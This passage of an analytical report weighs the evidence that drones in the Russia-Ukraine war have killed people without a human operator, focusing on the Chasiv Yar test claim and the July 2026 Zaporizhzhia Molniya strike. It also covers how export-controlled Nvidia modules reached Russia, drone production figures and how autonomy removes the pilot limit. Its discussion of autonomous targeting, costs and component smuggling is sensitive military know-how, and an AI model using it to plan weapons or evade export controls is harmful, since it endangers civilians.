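InternetUA also reports the response of a Ukrainian commander, who said that his pilots use only semi-autonomous systems and that people always make the key decisions. He was speaking for his own unit, so his statement does not contradict Kokhanovskyy's account of a single test elsewhere. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) calls confirmation unlikely because official policy requires a person to be involved in the final decision to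 strike.

Kokhanovskyy sells drones, and a story about machines that kill everything in an area advertises what his industry can do. But he told it at an event hosted by his country's embassy, and he described conduct that his government says it does not allow. If he had invented a success, he would probably also have claimed more than two soldiers and a truck. Both points make it less likely that he made the story up, but he could still have had the details wrong.

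Some retellings were less careful. Wilkins, in *Autonomous Robots Confirmed to Have Killed Human Soldiers*, reduced the ten quadcopters to one and wrote that it loitered for ten minutes before attacking. The "confirmed" in the headline refers to a later flight by a piloted drone, which is itself part of Kokhanovskyy's story. Small Wars Journal is more cautious, but it calls the ten drones "a small swarm", although nothing in the account suggests that they coordinated.

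### Fedorov on tests in Crimea

A month later a more senior source, Mykhailo Fedorov, described something similar. President Zelenskyy had dismissed him as defence minister on 15 July 2026, Euromaidan Press reported. In an interview after his removal, *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*, Fedorov said that if he moved to the private sector, he might join a firm working on a drone that chooses its targets with no radio connection to a pilot. He said Ukraine had tested the drone in strikes in Russian-occupied Crimea, but nobody had put it into mass production.

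Fedorov had run the ministry for six months and was in a good position to know. He was also considering a job in the industry, which gave him a reason to make the technology sound promising. He did not give dates, results or the number of drones, and he did not claim that anyone had died. If the drones were looking for parked aircraft or radars, the tests were closer to the Harpy than to the search near Chasiv Yar.

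His remark makes it harder to believe that Ukraine has never tried such weapons in combat, but it does not corroborate the Chasiv Yar test, which took place elsewhere and two years earlier. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* states the official position that a human still makes the decision to strike. The ministry could reconcile this with Fedorov's account by treating the tests as exceptions. It could also count the launch as the decision, but then almost every autonomous weapon would satisfy its rule.

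### How to test a claim of autonomous killing

A claim that a drone killed someone without an operator combines several smaller claims, and each needs its own evidence. The Libya and Chasiv Yar cases compare as follows.

| What must be true | What could show it | Libya, 2020 | Chasiv Yar, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drone was there | Wreckage or delivery records | The Panel lists the delivery | The maker's word |
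| It could select targets | Its software, or a demonstration | The Panel asserts it, STM denies it | The maker's word |
| The crew used that mode | Launch settings, or the crew's testimony | Unknown | The maker's word |
| Nobody had marked the target | A log or recording of the flight | Unknown | The maker's word |
| This drone killed someone | Video of the strike, or examination of the site | The Panel does not claim it | A later flight by piloted drones, as the maker describes it |

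The Libyan claim comes from a more authoritative body, but it leaves out the points that matter most. Kokhanovskyy's account covers every point and carries his name, but it depends entirely on him. It is the better evidence that drones have killed people without an operator, because he at least says it happened and describes how. It probably did happen roughly as he says. One more independent witness, such as a member of the launch crew, would make the claim much stronger.

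Better evidence is scarce partly because of how these drones work. An ordinary FPV drone sends video to the pilot, whose equipment can record it, so the unit can later check what the pilot saw and when he attacked. A drone with no link processes the images on board and sends nothing back, so the enemy has no radio signal to intercept, and any record the drone keeps is on board when it explodes. Small Wars Journal notes that such an attack may leave no operator logs or video feeds, which makes violations harder to verify and easier to deny.

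A second drone can film the site afterwards, as happened near Chasiv Yar. Its footage may show a burnt truck and two bodies, but not whether a person or the software chose them as targets. On a contested front, a shell or a piloted drone may have killed the men earlier. The side that launched the drone knows how it set the software, and the side it attacked may hold the wreckage. Either side can choose to publish only what suits it.

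Wreckage may not show whether a drone attacked without an operator. "The Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually," Kallenborn told The Verge, because the difference is in the programming. Even if a drone's computer holds target-recognition software, a pilot might have locked onto the target before jamming cut the link. A missing radio signal does not prove autonomy either, since a fibre-optic drone has a pilot but sends no radio signal.

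The most convincing evidence would be a wreck with recognition software but no radio receiver or cable, found beside a target that had arrived after the launch. No pilot could have steered such a drone in flight, and nobody could have entered the target's position beforehand. Neither the Panel nor Kokhanovskyy offered such evidence. For Zaporizhzhia, Katola (2026) reports in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* that investigators at least had a computer from the wreckage with its recognition code still readable.

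## Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, where a Russian drone chose its own target

On the afternoon of 6 July 2026, about six Russian drones flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. They were Molniyas ("lightning"), mass-produced fixed-wing drones built for one-way attacks. One of them failed to get round a building beside the station and exploded. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), the blast killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

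The first official account did not mention AI. prm.ua's *In Zaporizhia, a Russian drone attacked a gas station* quoted Ivan Fedorov, head of the regional administration, as saying that a drone had struck the station's grounds. He reported that two people had died and nine were injured, among the injured an eight-year-old boy. The death toll later rose to three. Later accounts placed the impact at a nearby wall, though an explosion there could have damaged the cars that Fedorov mentioned. CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) describes shrapnel scattering over the area.

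Seven weeks later, on 24 August, the New York Times published an investigation into the strike. Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators told the newspaper that the Molniya had no pilot and that its software had picked the final target.

### The evidence from the wreckage

The case for autonomy rests on several findings, which do not all concern the same drones. Meduza's *NYT: A fully autonomous Russian AI drone* (2026) describes them in the most detail.

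| Finding | What it supports | Which drones it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| No antenna for a control link | No pilot steered the drone by radio | Wrecks that investigators examined |
| No radio signals in flight | Nobody was watching video from the drone | The whole group of about six |
| A camera and an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer for robots and machine vision | The drone could analyse images on board | Two wrecks that reporters saw, and others that investigators described |
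| Stored images of the terrain | The drone could keep to its route by sight | Computers that investigators could read |
| Code showing which types of object to attack | The software could pick out a target | Computers that investigators could read |

Radio silence alone would be weak evidence that the drones had no pilot. The Ukrainian news site ZN.ua reported on 1 July that Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio expert who advised Ukraine's defence minister, had already warned that some Molniyas used frequencies most detectors miss. Many Molniyas still had pilots, and according to the Russian news site Lenta.ru, Beskrestnov wrote in July that Russia had begun to control some of them through a longer-range drone. But the missing antennas make a hidden radio link much less likely. A fibre-optic cable could explain both the silence and the lack of an antenna, but some of the drones failed to explode and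 stayed largely intact, and investigators are unlikely to have missed a reel of cable in them.

The evidence that no pilot flew these drones is therefore strong, but it is harder to show that the software chose a target. A Jetson Orin can run recognition software, but an army could also use one only for navigation. The terrain images are also evidence of navigation, because a drone flying by sight to a programmed point would need them too.

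The remaining evidence is the code. Ukrainian experts said it showed what kinds of target the drone had learned to recognise and attack, reportedly including propane tanks. This is good evidence of what the software could do, but it does not show what the software did on 6 July. A petrol station and its tanks do not move, so a person could have entered the exact aiming point before launch. A flight log might show whether anyone did, but Meduza and The Insider do not mention one.

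The accounts differ on which drones the readable computers came from. Meduza refers to the computer in "the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia", although several drones attacked the city. The Insider says experts found the Jetson Orins in the wreckage of other Russian drones. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* says investigators read modules from this attack and from intact test drones. Ukrainian officials showed reporters two wrecks, and the reporters photographed the module in each, but Meduza notes that the fatal drone's wreckage does not appear in the newspaper's article. Investigators may have inferred the fatal drone's design partly from the others. That would be reasonable, since it flew in the same silent group, but it is weaker evidence than a readable computer from the fatal drone itself.

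All the forensic findings come from Ukraine, which has an obvious interest in showing Russian weapons to be reckless and in getting stricter sanctions. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) attributes the claim to Ukraine in its headline, but many other headlines did not. Russia has not publicly acknowledged the incident, according to Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*.

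Two pieces of evidence support the Ukrainian account. The New York Times sent its photographs to Nvidia, which confirmed that they showed its Jetson Orin. Beskrestnov had also published pictures of a Molniya with a computer and a camera but no control antenna five days before the strike, so the pictures could not have been made up to explain these deaths. The fatal drone very likely had no pilot, and its software was probably choosing where to strike.

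### What the person chose and what the machine chose

According to investigators' reconstruction, a person chose the petrol station and programmed the drone to fly there. The drone navigated by comparing the ground with stored images. Near the station, its software had to find an object of a type it had been trained to recognise, select it and steer the drone into it. The machine performed four of the five steps of an attack mission, and the person and the machine shared the other, the choice of target.

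The human part of that choice, the decision that petrol stations were worth attacking, fits a wider campaign. By the start of July Beskrestnov was saying that Russia had begun burning Ukrainian petrol stations on a large scale with Shaheds, its long-range attack drones. The news agency UNN reported that a Russian drone hit another petrol station in Zaporizhzhia three days after the strike, killing one person and injuring three. Its report does not mention AI.

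Many accounts nevertheless call the drone fully autonomous. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands Zaporizhzhia's air defences, told the New York Times that "machines are making decisions to strike". Dubow writes in *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* (2026) that the drone "determined targets on its own". Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe the three deaths were the first Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop.

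There is a good case for this description, because nobody could approve the strike, correct it or call it off once the drone was in the air. The drone also fits a strict definition that Euromaidan Press had used before the strike, in which a fully autonomous weapon navigates, detects, selects and strikes without a human pilot, "all in one package". The outlet had concluded from more than a dozen interviews that no such weapon existed yet.

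On the other reading, a person selected the target and the software only worked out which part of it to hit. The drone would then be more like one with terminal guidance, but with a much longer flight beforehand. The Pentagon's directive gives this reading some support, since the propane tanks at one station are arguably as specific a target as a particular formation of battle tanks.

We could decide between the two readings more easily if we knew what the drone would have done had it found no propane tanks. If it would have dived at a programmed point in the station, the person's choice determined nearly everything, but the software had far more freedom if the drone would have kept searching and attacked a lorry in the next street. The code might show what it would have done, but the investigators' reported findings cover only the types of object.

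The drone meets the usual definition of an autonomous weapon system if it picked the object it would attack, even from a handful at one address. "Fully autonomous" would then fairly describe the flight but be misleading about the whole attack, because a person decided to send explosives to a petrol station in a city in the afternoon, and that decision put the civilians in danger. The crew in the Chasiv Yar test reportedly chose only an area. One of the main disputes about these weapons is whether choosing a place is enough control over a strike.

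Claims that the strike was a "first" also need care. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called it the first documented case in which a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killed civilians. CNN Brasil broadened this to the first deaths caused by any AI-operated equipment, but such equipment had reportedly already killed soldiers near Chasiv Yar.

### How the drone missed

The three people died because the drone crashed on the way to its target. According to Tom's Hardware, it failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and detonated near people sheltering below. No published account explains the crash. The software may have flown the drone too low or off its route, or it may have had no way to detect a building in its path.

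Whatever the cause, being good at recognising a propane tank does not help a drone fly round an apartment building. A test of this drone's object recognition would have missed the fault that killed the people by the wall. Much of the argument over autonomous weapons is about mistaken identity, but nobody has suggested that the drone mistook those people for a target.

Piloted drones crash into buildings too, and we can't conclude from one accident that software does so more often. But a pilot who sees a wall ahead can try to turn away, or aim for open ground if the drone is failing. Nobody could do this with the Molniya, because it had no link for steering it. Drones with terminal guidance have the same weakness only in the last stretch of flight, but the Molniya had it for the whole flight, including over the city.

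People on the ground also lose a warning, because many Ukrainians rely on detectors that pick up a drone's radio signals. On 3 July, three days before the strike, the Ukrainian news site DSnews reported that Beskrestnov had warned people in Zaporizhzhia that the detector "no longer saves you". Some people at the site evidently knew of the danger, since those who died were near others who had taken shelter, but they had chosen a spot beside the wall that the drone hit.

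A direct hit on propane tanks might have started a fire that killed more people than the crash did. The strike also shows a weakness in using cost per hit as a measure. The drone counts as a miss, so its price only raises the average cost of a hit, and the three deaths are left out.

### From the V2U to the Molniya

Russia had been working on such drones since at least 2025. That October, Ukrainian forces near Pokrovsk intercepted a V2U, which Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* describes as an attack drone that identifies and selects targets independently. Beskrestnov thought Russia was using the V2U to train a neural network. He found the same arrangement of computer and camera on a Molniya and called it "a bad sign".

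His own wording leaves it uncertain how autonomous the drones were. On 1 July 2026 he wrote that target search, navigation and the strike would "soon" be fully autonomous. Two days later he published a picture of what he called the autonomous version of the Molniya and said Russia had begun using it on a large scale in Zaporizhzhia. The drones had probably not changed in two days. He may have learned more about the software, or he may have started using "autonomous" for any drone that flew without a link. Frontliner's description of the V2U may be similarly loose.

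The move to the Molniya matters because Russia already mass-produces this cheap drone. If the same software works on it, the army can have many autonomous drones without developing a new type of aircraft.

Ukrainian officials date the first tests of AI-guided Molniyas in Zaporizhzhia to May 2026. The drone news site sUAS News (2026) reports that Ukrainian units first shot some down near the city in late June. The article prominently names the interceptors' brand, so it may be partly promotional, but it indicates that the drones were in the area before the strike and that defenders could stop them.

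The flights can be both "tests" and "use on a large scale", because an army can test a weapon by launching many of them at a real city. Meduza reports that the drones came in successive large attacks. It is less clear how Russia learns from these flights, since the drones send no video back. The engineers may depend on footage from other drones or on reports of the damage.

### How the chip reached Russia

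A Jetson Orin costs a few hundred dollars, while a Ukrainian guidance module costs about $70. The Jetson probably costs more because it also has to navigate across country and then search the image for a target.

As an illustration, adding a $300 computer to a $500 drone would raise its price by 60 percent. The hit rate would then have to rise by more than 60 percent, for example from 15 percent to above 24 percent, to reduce the cost per hit. Nobody has published a hit rate for the AI-guided Molniyas. Russia might think the computer worth the money even if the hit rate stayed the same, because it replaces the pilot during the attack and makes jamming the control link useless. At $300 each, computers for a thousand drones would cost $300,000.

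Nvidia does not sell the module in Russia, and Western governments restrict exports of such electronics there. The company told Gizmodo that these were "consumer-grade products" for students, developers and startups, and that it could not track them after sale. It promised "appropriate action" against any customer who broke US export controls. It also said the Jetson computers were not designed for military use, and acknowledged to the New York Times that third-party resellers offer them widely.

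Nvidia's answer is plausible, and it explains why the controls failed. Export controls work best on goods that few companies buy and that sellers can trace to the end user. Robotics firms and universities have ordinary reasons to buy a Jetson Orin. A reseller can sell it to another reseller in a different country, and by the time it reaches Russia the manufacturer may have no connection with the buyer.

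Much of this trade runs through China. The Insider cites US officials who describe China and Hong Kong as major transshipment points, and a Ukrainian estimate that about 60 percent of the foreign components in Russian weapons arrive through China. The New York Times also found a "Made in China" stamp on the circuit board that carried the chip, but the stamp alone does not show the route, since factories in China make electronics for the whole world.

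Russia probably wasn't relying only on modules it bought before the restrictions. On 12 August 2026, Ukrainian military intelligence reported finding another Jetson Orin, with markings showing it was made in March 2025, in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom. Sweeping Western controls had been in place for years by then, so that module reached Russia in spite of them.

The problem goes well beyond Nvidia. *Russia’s New Geran-5 Drone Is Basically a Cruise Missile*, from the Ukrainian government outlet UNITED24 Media, reports that Ukrainian intelligence counted 93 foreign-made electronic components in that drone. Stricter enforcement might still make the parts more expensive or delay deliveries, which could matter a good deal to a missile programme that needs a rare component. It is less likely to stop a weapon whose most sophisticated part is a civilian computer costing a few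 hundred dollars. If Russia did lose access to the Jetson Orin, it could probably still build simpler terminal guidance, since Ukrainian firms do that with much cheaper hardware.

### Attacks since July

By September, Beskrestnov, whom Lenta.ru now described as an adviser to Ukraine's president, was saying that Russia was actively using Molniyas loaded with the characteristics of particular buildings and vehicles. A drone that searches for vehicles is more likely to attack something no person has picked, because a vehicle, unlike a building, may arrive after the launch. Lenta.ru took the remarks from a Telegram channel's account of an interview, and they include no specific example of such a strike.

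Russia attacked Kyiv on 2 December with drones that had an autonomous guidance system, according to *Ukraine Drone Brief* (Kryzhanivska, 2026). The newsletter also reports that Russia now has drones and cruise missiles that navigate without satellites, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. It does not say that the drones over Kyiv did this, so "autonomous guidance" may mean only that they navigated there on their own.

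Kryzhanivska also describes recent daytime attacks by dozens of jet-powered drones. Attack drones do better at night, when they are harder to see, but analysts think Russia is flying them by day to train and calibrate autonomous systems. That would make sense for software that depends on cameras, although daytime attacks also disrupt work and wear down air defences.

These reports point to wider use, but none of them documents another death caused by a drone that chose its own target. McAuliffe (2026), a weapons expert, wrote in September in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* that a battlefield dominated by such weapons had "not yet arrived". McAuliffe thought it plausible that hundreds or thousands of them would be operating within a few years, partly because Russia and Ukraine were already producing so many drones.

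## How Ukraine and Russia came to build millions of small attack drones a year

Russia had about 2,000 military drones of all kinds when it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Samuel Bendett, who studies Russian drones, gave that figure at a CSIS event in May 2025 and contrasted it with the millions that the two armies were using by then. By 2026 each country was building several million a year, most of them FPV drones. The exact numbers are uncertain because officials on both sides often quote plans and factory capacity, which can far exceed the number of drones soldiers receive.

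### Ukraine's output

Ukraine built 800,000 drones of all types in 2023, 2.2 million in 2024 and at least 4 million in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* (2026). Serhiy Boev, a deputy defence minister, said Ukraine planned to build 7 million in 2026.

In December 2025 Ukraine's defence minister, Denys Shmyhal, said the armed forces would have received 3 million FPV drones by the end of the year. That was almost two and a half times as many as the year before, according to *Ukraine's Armed Forces obtain 3 million FPV drones in 2025* (Hubina, 2025), so about 1.2 million were delivered in 2024.

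The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) put Ukrainian factories' capacity at over 8 million FPV drones a year, more than two and a half times what the army had just received. Some of that capacity was probably new, but a gap this wide suggests the factories also had too few orders.

Estimates for 2026 are much further apart. President Zelenskyy said in July that Ukraine was making 10 million drones a year and aimed to reach 20 million with foreign support (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). In a November interview with РБК-Україна, Yehor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, estimated the year's output of FPV drones at 8 to 9 million, not counting bombers, fixed-wing drones and interceptors (*Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів*). The technology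 site TechRadar reports that the industry was on track for 5 to 6 million aerial and naval drones in total.

Procurement records provide a rough check. By 11 October 2026, the Ukrainian defence ministry's purchasing agency had ordered 54 percent more FPV drones than in all of 2025, according to Укрінформ's *Із початку року Міноборони законтрактувало на 300% більше БПЛА* (2026). The ministry gave no totals, but the agency supplied 2.4 million of the army's 3 million FPV drones in 2025. If it ordered about as many as it delivered that year, its 2026 orders had reached about 3.7 million. If other channels again provided a fifth of the drones, as they did in 2025, the total ordered by October would be about 4.6 million.

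This is far below Firsov's estimate, although the agency had almost three months left to sign contracts. His figure is close to the official capacity, so he may have been describing what the factories could make. The army probably received between 4 and 9 million FPV drones in 2026, and the evidence is better for the lower half of that range.

These numbers can be inflated when they are repeated. The same ministry release said that deliveries had risen to almost 3.7 times their earlier level, an increase of almost 270 percent. The headline of Powers (2026), *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*, misreported this as a 370 percent jump in production.

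### Russia's output

Russia doesn't publish detailed production figures, so the evidence consists of remarks by its officials and estimates by Ukraine. Denis Manturov, a first deputy prime minister, told the newspaper Kommersant in June 2026, in an interview summarised by the state news agency TASS, that Russian companies could supply over 15,000 FPV drones a day. He said they took a month to make that many in 2023. These figures imply output of about 180,000 FPV drones a year in 2023 and a capacity of about 5.5 million a year in 2026.

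In July 2024, Russia's defence minister said that factories were making nearly 4,000 FPV drones a day, according to Savage in *Ukraine conflict*. That rate would give 1.4 million in a full year, which matches President Putin's 2024 figure for drones of all types. The Moscow Times (2026) describes Putin's figure as a plan, while a Bloomberg article on the Indian site ThePrint describes it as output. Russia probably met the plan, since *Autonomous Systems Wage War* reports that in April 2025 Putin put the past year's production at 1.5 million.

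Bendett estimated that Russia used up to 4 million drones in 2024 and Ukraine 1.5 million. His figure for Russia is 2.5 million higher than Putin's. Imported civilian drones and gifts from volunteers could explain some of that difference, but hardly all of it, so 4 million is best read as an upper limit.

The main source for 2025 and 2026 is Ukraine. Its General Staff said Russia planned to build more than 7 million FPV drones in 2026, 3 million more than in 2025 (RBC-Ukraine, 2026), which implies about 4 million in 2025. General Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's top commander, later put the planned total at 7.3 million, or 20,000 a day.

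Russian production of several million drones a year is credible, even if neither side's figure is exact. Ukraine has a reason to quote high numbers for Russia, because it is asking its allies for money, but Russia's own figure, Manturov's 15,000 a day, is three quarters of Syrskyi's 20,000. A much lower estimate of 1.2 to 1.8 million a year, which TechRadar attributes to Ukrainian intelligence, appears to date from 2024.

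The highest figures are for capacity or planned use. Vasily Shpak, a Russian deputy industry minister, said the country's industry could make about 15 million drones a year "of all types and classes" (www1.ru, *Russia is capable of producing about 15 million drones annually*, 2026). In November 2026 the EU's defence commissioner, Andrius Kubilius, warned that Russia planned to use 20 million drones against Ukraine in 2027 (Билык, *20 миллионов дронов*, 2026). His figure exceeds Shpak's estimate for the whole industry, and he gave it while the EU was preparing funding for Ukrainian weapons.

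| Year | Ukraine, all drones | Ukraine, FPV drones | Russia, all drones | Russia, FPV drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | no total | no total | fleet of about 2,000 at the invasion | no total |
| 2023 | 800,000 built | no total | no total | about 180,000 (from Manturov's monthly rate) |
| 2024 | 2.2 million built | about 1.2 million delivered | 1.4 to 1.5 million built, by Putin's figures | 1.4 million a year at July's rate |
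| 2025 | at least 4 million built | 3 million delivered | no total | about 4 million, by Ukraine's estimate |
| 2026 | 7 million planned, 10 million claimed | about 4.6 million ordered by October, 8 to 9 million built by Firsov's estimate | capacity of 15 million claimed | 7.3 million planned, by Ukraine's estimate; capacity of 5.5 million, by Russia's |

### What one drone costs

Before the invasion, the most common drone at the front was the Chinese DJI Mavic, a camera drone that cost about $2,000. Bondar told the CSIS audience that soldiers mostly bought their own and could not afford many. The average FPV drone cost $200 to $1,000 in 2025, and in July 2026 a Ukrainian crew destroyed a Russian helicopter with one that cost $400 (Chiu, 2026, *Ukraine Kills Russia’s $19M Mi-28 Helicopter With $400 FPV Drone*).

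No good year-by-year price series exists, and these figures don't show that FPV drones became cheaper. But according to Bondar, their typical size grew from 7 inches in 2022 to as much as 13 inches in 2024 and 2025, because they had to carry more equipment. If the price stayed about the same, buyers were getting more for their money.

The price of the drone may also leave out the explosive. Syrskyi listed Russia's plan for 7.8 million drone warheads and other payloads separately from its 7.3 million FPV drones, so a price calculated by dividing a budget by a number of drones depends on what the budget covers. Ukraine's purchasing agency, for example, signed drone contracts worth more than 333 billion hryvnias (several billion dollars) in the first half of 2026, according to Багнет's *ДОТ за пів року законтрактував дронів на понад 333 млрд гривень*. Those contracts included different kinds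 of drone, so the total is little help in estimating the price of an FPV.

At $500 each, the 3 million FPV drones that Ukraine received in 2025 would have cost $1.5 billion. The 7.3 million that Russia planned for 2026 would cost about $3.7 billion at the same price. In early 2024 Russia announced 100 billion roubles, then worth $1.1 billion, for developing and producing military drones over three years, according to Mind.ua's *Military expert points to Achilles' heel in Russian drone production*. That is about $370 million a year, a tenth of what the 2026 plan would cost. The state has probably spent far more than it first announced, although Russian drones could instead cost far less than $500 each.

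### Why output could grow so fast

Ukraine was short of artillery shells in 2023, and its security council describes FPV drones as a response to that shortage. The arms industry could not fill the gap quickly because a shell factory takes a long time to build, and such a factory can make little else. FPV drones are mostly made of parts that already existed for hobbyists and civilian drone makers, so a new producer could buy them and needed little machinery of its own. The cost of starting, *F* in the formula given earlier, is therefore very low.

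Starting a drone company costs little, so many small firms can enter the business. More than 160 companies make FPV drones in Ukraine, from large factories to start-ups. Together they can make 8 million a year, an average of about 50,000 each, or 140 a day. Capacity is surely spread unevenly, but with an average that low, Ukraine did not need giant plants. It could expand by adding workshops, and Russia cannot stop production by bombing one of them.

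Demand came from the state and from donors. According to Firsov, Zelenskyy announced a plan at the end of 2023 for about a million drones, more than Ukraine had built that year. Such a promise matters because small firms are unlikely to stock up on parts unless they expect someone to buy the drones. Private and non-profit donors also pay many of the small workshops directly, according to the newsletter Trench Art.

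Russia's build-up began with an order from Putin in December 2022 to expand drone development, and the government later issued a list of 28 instructions, according to Savage. Public money followed, some of it from the city of Moscow. The Insider reports that tens of billions of roubles from the city budget pay for production at companies in the Moscow Innovation Cluster, a city-backed group of technology firms. One of the companies, Sibiryachok, said its output had passed 70,000 drones a year.

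Analysts disagree about how centralised Russian production is. A Russian blogger quoted in Trench Art complained that the government had monopolised FPV production, which invited fraud and slowed the work. He was explaining why verified Ukrainian FPV strikes outnumbered Russian ones by at least three to one when both countries were making 100,000 or more drones a month. Bendett described a fast-growing community of Russian volunteers and start-ups, which he called the first semblance of a private arms industry in the country's history. The blogger may have been describing an earlier period, or the state may control the large orders while volunteers design new models and supply individual units. Either way, Russia's later growth shows that central control did not prevent mass production.

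Feedback from the front also sped up development. Bendett said that the cycle of developing and testing a drone had shrunk from years to weeks, or at most several months. A slow cycle would have wasted money even on cheap drones, because a large batch loses much of its value when the enemy starts jamming the frequency it uses. Small firms that talk to soldiers can change the next batch, but the army ends up with many different models, which complicates training and repairs.

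### What limits production

A factory can make only as many drones as its scarcest input allows. Extra motors don't raise output if batteries are short, and the factory also needs a buyer for the drones.

Money was probably Ukraine's scarcest input in 2025. If its factories could have made 8 million FPV drones and the army received 3 million, the other 5 million would have cost about $2.5 billion at $500 each. Foreign money has since become much more important. Germany confirmed that it had paid for 50,000 drones from the company whose drone destroyed the helicopter. In October 2026 the EU paid Ukraine €1.2 billion ($1.4 billion) for drones and missiles, enough for 2.8 million $500 drones if spent on nothing else. Powers reports that another €15.4 billion of EU defence support for 2026 remained unspent. The ministry attributed the year's rise in orders to both foreign partners and the growth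 of Ukrainian industry.

Russia's factories seem closer to their limit. Its industry minister, Anton Alikhanov, said in July 2026 that defence plants were working at full capacity in three or four shifts, according to Lenta.ru. He was describing the whole arms industry, but drone makers compete with it for workers and electronics.

Both countries depend on China for parts. China makes most of the world's lithium batteries and most of the rare-earth magnets that small electric motors need. It has banned the sale of key drone and microelectronic components to Ukraine, and CSIS lists the ban among the pressures that shaped the Ukrainian industry. Ukraine's security council says the country now makes components locally. This helps, but a Ukrainian-made motor may still contain a Chinese magnet. A factory that depends on one imported material can be stopped almost as easily as one that imports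 whole motors.

The ban evidently did not stop Ukraine from increasing production several times over. Resellers in other countries can pass on civilian parts, as they did with the Nvidia computers in Russian drones, so such a ban mainly makes parts more expensive and deliveries less reliable. China could hurt drone production much more by restricting sales to everyone, but its own manufacturers would lose their customers.

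Russia buys more freely from China than Ukraine does, but still treats its dependence as a risk. Leaked documents from Rosatom, the state nuclear company, describe expanding a carbon-fibre plant in Tatarstan, which would reduce imports from China, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Targets 28,000 Additional Strike Drones Per Year via Rosatom Factory Expansion*. The fibre is for long-range drones, and no similar plan for FPV motors or batteries is publicly known.

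Production of explosives is harder to expand than production of airframes. A small workshop can assemble a drone, but military explosives come from specialised chemical plants, and artillery needs them too. Drones therefore eased the shortage of shells without removing the need for explosives. Russia appears to have planned for this, since Syrskyi's figures show slightly more warheads than FPV drones, and some of the warheads were for other types of drone.

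### The limit that autonomy removes

An FPV drone also needs a pilot. An army with *P* pilots who can each handle *k* drones at a time can have at most *P* × *k* drones in the air, however many it has in its warehouses. For ordinary FPV drones, *k* is 1.

In December 2026 Russia's deputy defence minister, Yunus-bek Yevkurov, said that the armed forces had trained more than 7,000 FPV operators and more than 4,000 instructors that year (Коммерсантъ, *В Минобороны заявили о подготовке 7 тыс. операторов FPV-дронов за 2026 год*, 2026). The figures leave out pilots trained in earlier years and perhaps those trained by their own units. The number of instructors is very high for 7,000 pupils, so Russia may be preparing to train many more.

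If Russia had only these 7,000 pilots, each would have to fly about three missions a day to use up 20,000 new drones a day (20,000 ÷ 7,000 ≈ 2.9). That is demanding over a whole year, but the missions are short and Russia has other pilots, so the number of pilots doesn't clearly limit how many drones an army can use in a year.

The number of pilots limits how many drones can attack together. The 7,000 pilots could fly 7,000 drones at once only if all of them were on duty, which never happens. They work in shifts along a very long front, and the army needs some for defence. Yevkurov, for example, mentioned 500 crews for FPV interceptors. An attack by thousands of piloted drones on one city or one stretch of front would take most of the country's trained operators away from everything else.

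Software relieves this limit to different degrees, depending on what it does.

| Software on the drone | What the pilot still does | Drones per pilot at once | Added cost for 7,000 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | everything | 1 | none |
| Terminal guidance, $70 | finds and chooses the target | 1, free slightly earlier | $490,000 |
| Navigation and target selection, about $300 | nothing after launch | no limit | $2.1 million |

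The cheap Ukrainian module does little to increase *k*. A drone that locks on from 2,000 metres and flies at 100 km/h reaches its target in 72 seconds, so the pilot saves about a minute. The module increases *P* instead, because training pilots to use it takes little time.

A computer like the one in the Molniya removes the limit, so Russia could launch 7,000 more drones at once without any extra pilots. At $500 for each drone and $300 for its computer, they would cost $5.6 million, including $2.1 million for the computers. Training another 7,000 operators at the 2026 rate would take a year.

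In an intermediate arrangement, one person directs several drones. *Autonomous Systems Wage War* reports that Ukraine regularly attacks with small swarms that coordinate under a single pilot. "You set the target and they do the rest," a Ukrainian officer said. CSIS had found only small experiments in early 2025, so either practice had changed quickly or the two sources use "swarm" differently. If one pilot could direct five drones, 7,000 pilots could direct 35,000. Powers reports that Britain has since signed an agreement with Ukraine to develop AI drone swarms using Ukrainian battlefield data.

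Even once pilots are no longer scarce, an army will still need people to transport, prepare and launch the drones, and this will limit how many it can use. Fitting a $300 computer to all 7.3 million of Russia's planned FPV drones would cost about $2.2 billion. Chips could also run short, since smugglers who can supply a few thousand Nvidia modules might not be able to supply millions. But an army would not need to equip every drone. It could keep pilots for most missions and save the autonomous drones for attacks that require large numbers.

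### American prices and Chinese capacity

The United States spends far more on its armed forces than either country but makes far fewer small attack drones. Euromaidan Press, citing Bloomberg, puts American production at about 100,000 combat drones a year. An earlier plan to deploy thousands of cheap drones had fallen short of expectations by autumn 2025, according to *Autonomous Systems Wage War*.

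The Pentagon's main attempt to catch up is the Drone Dominance programme. Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, set out its targets in December 2025. In the first of four phases, 12 companies were to supply 30,000 one-way attack drones at $5,000 each, a total of $150 million. By the last phase, five companies were to supply 150,000 drones at $2,300 each. Ukraine's factories could build the first order in less than a day and a half at a rate of 8 million drones a year.

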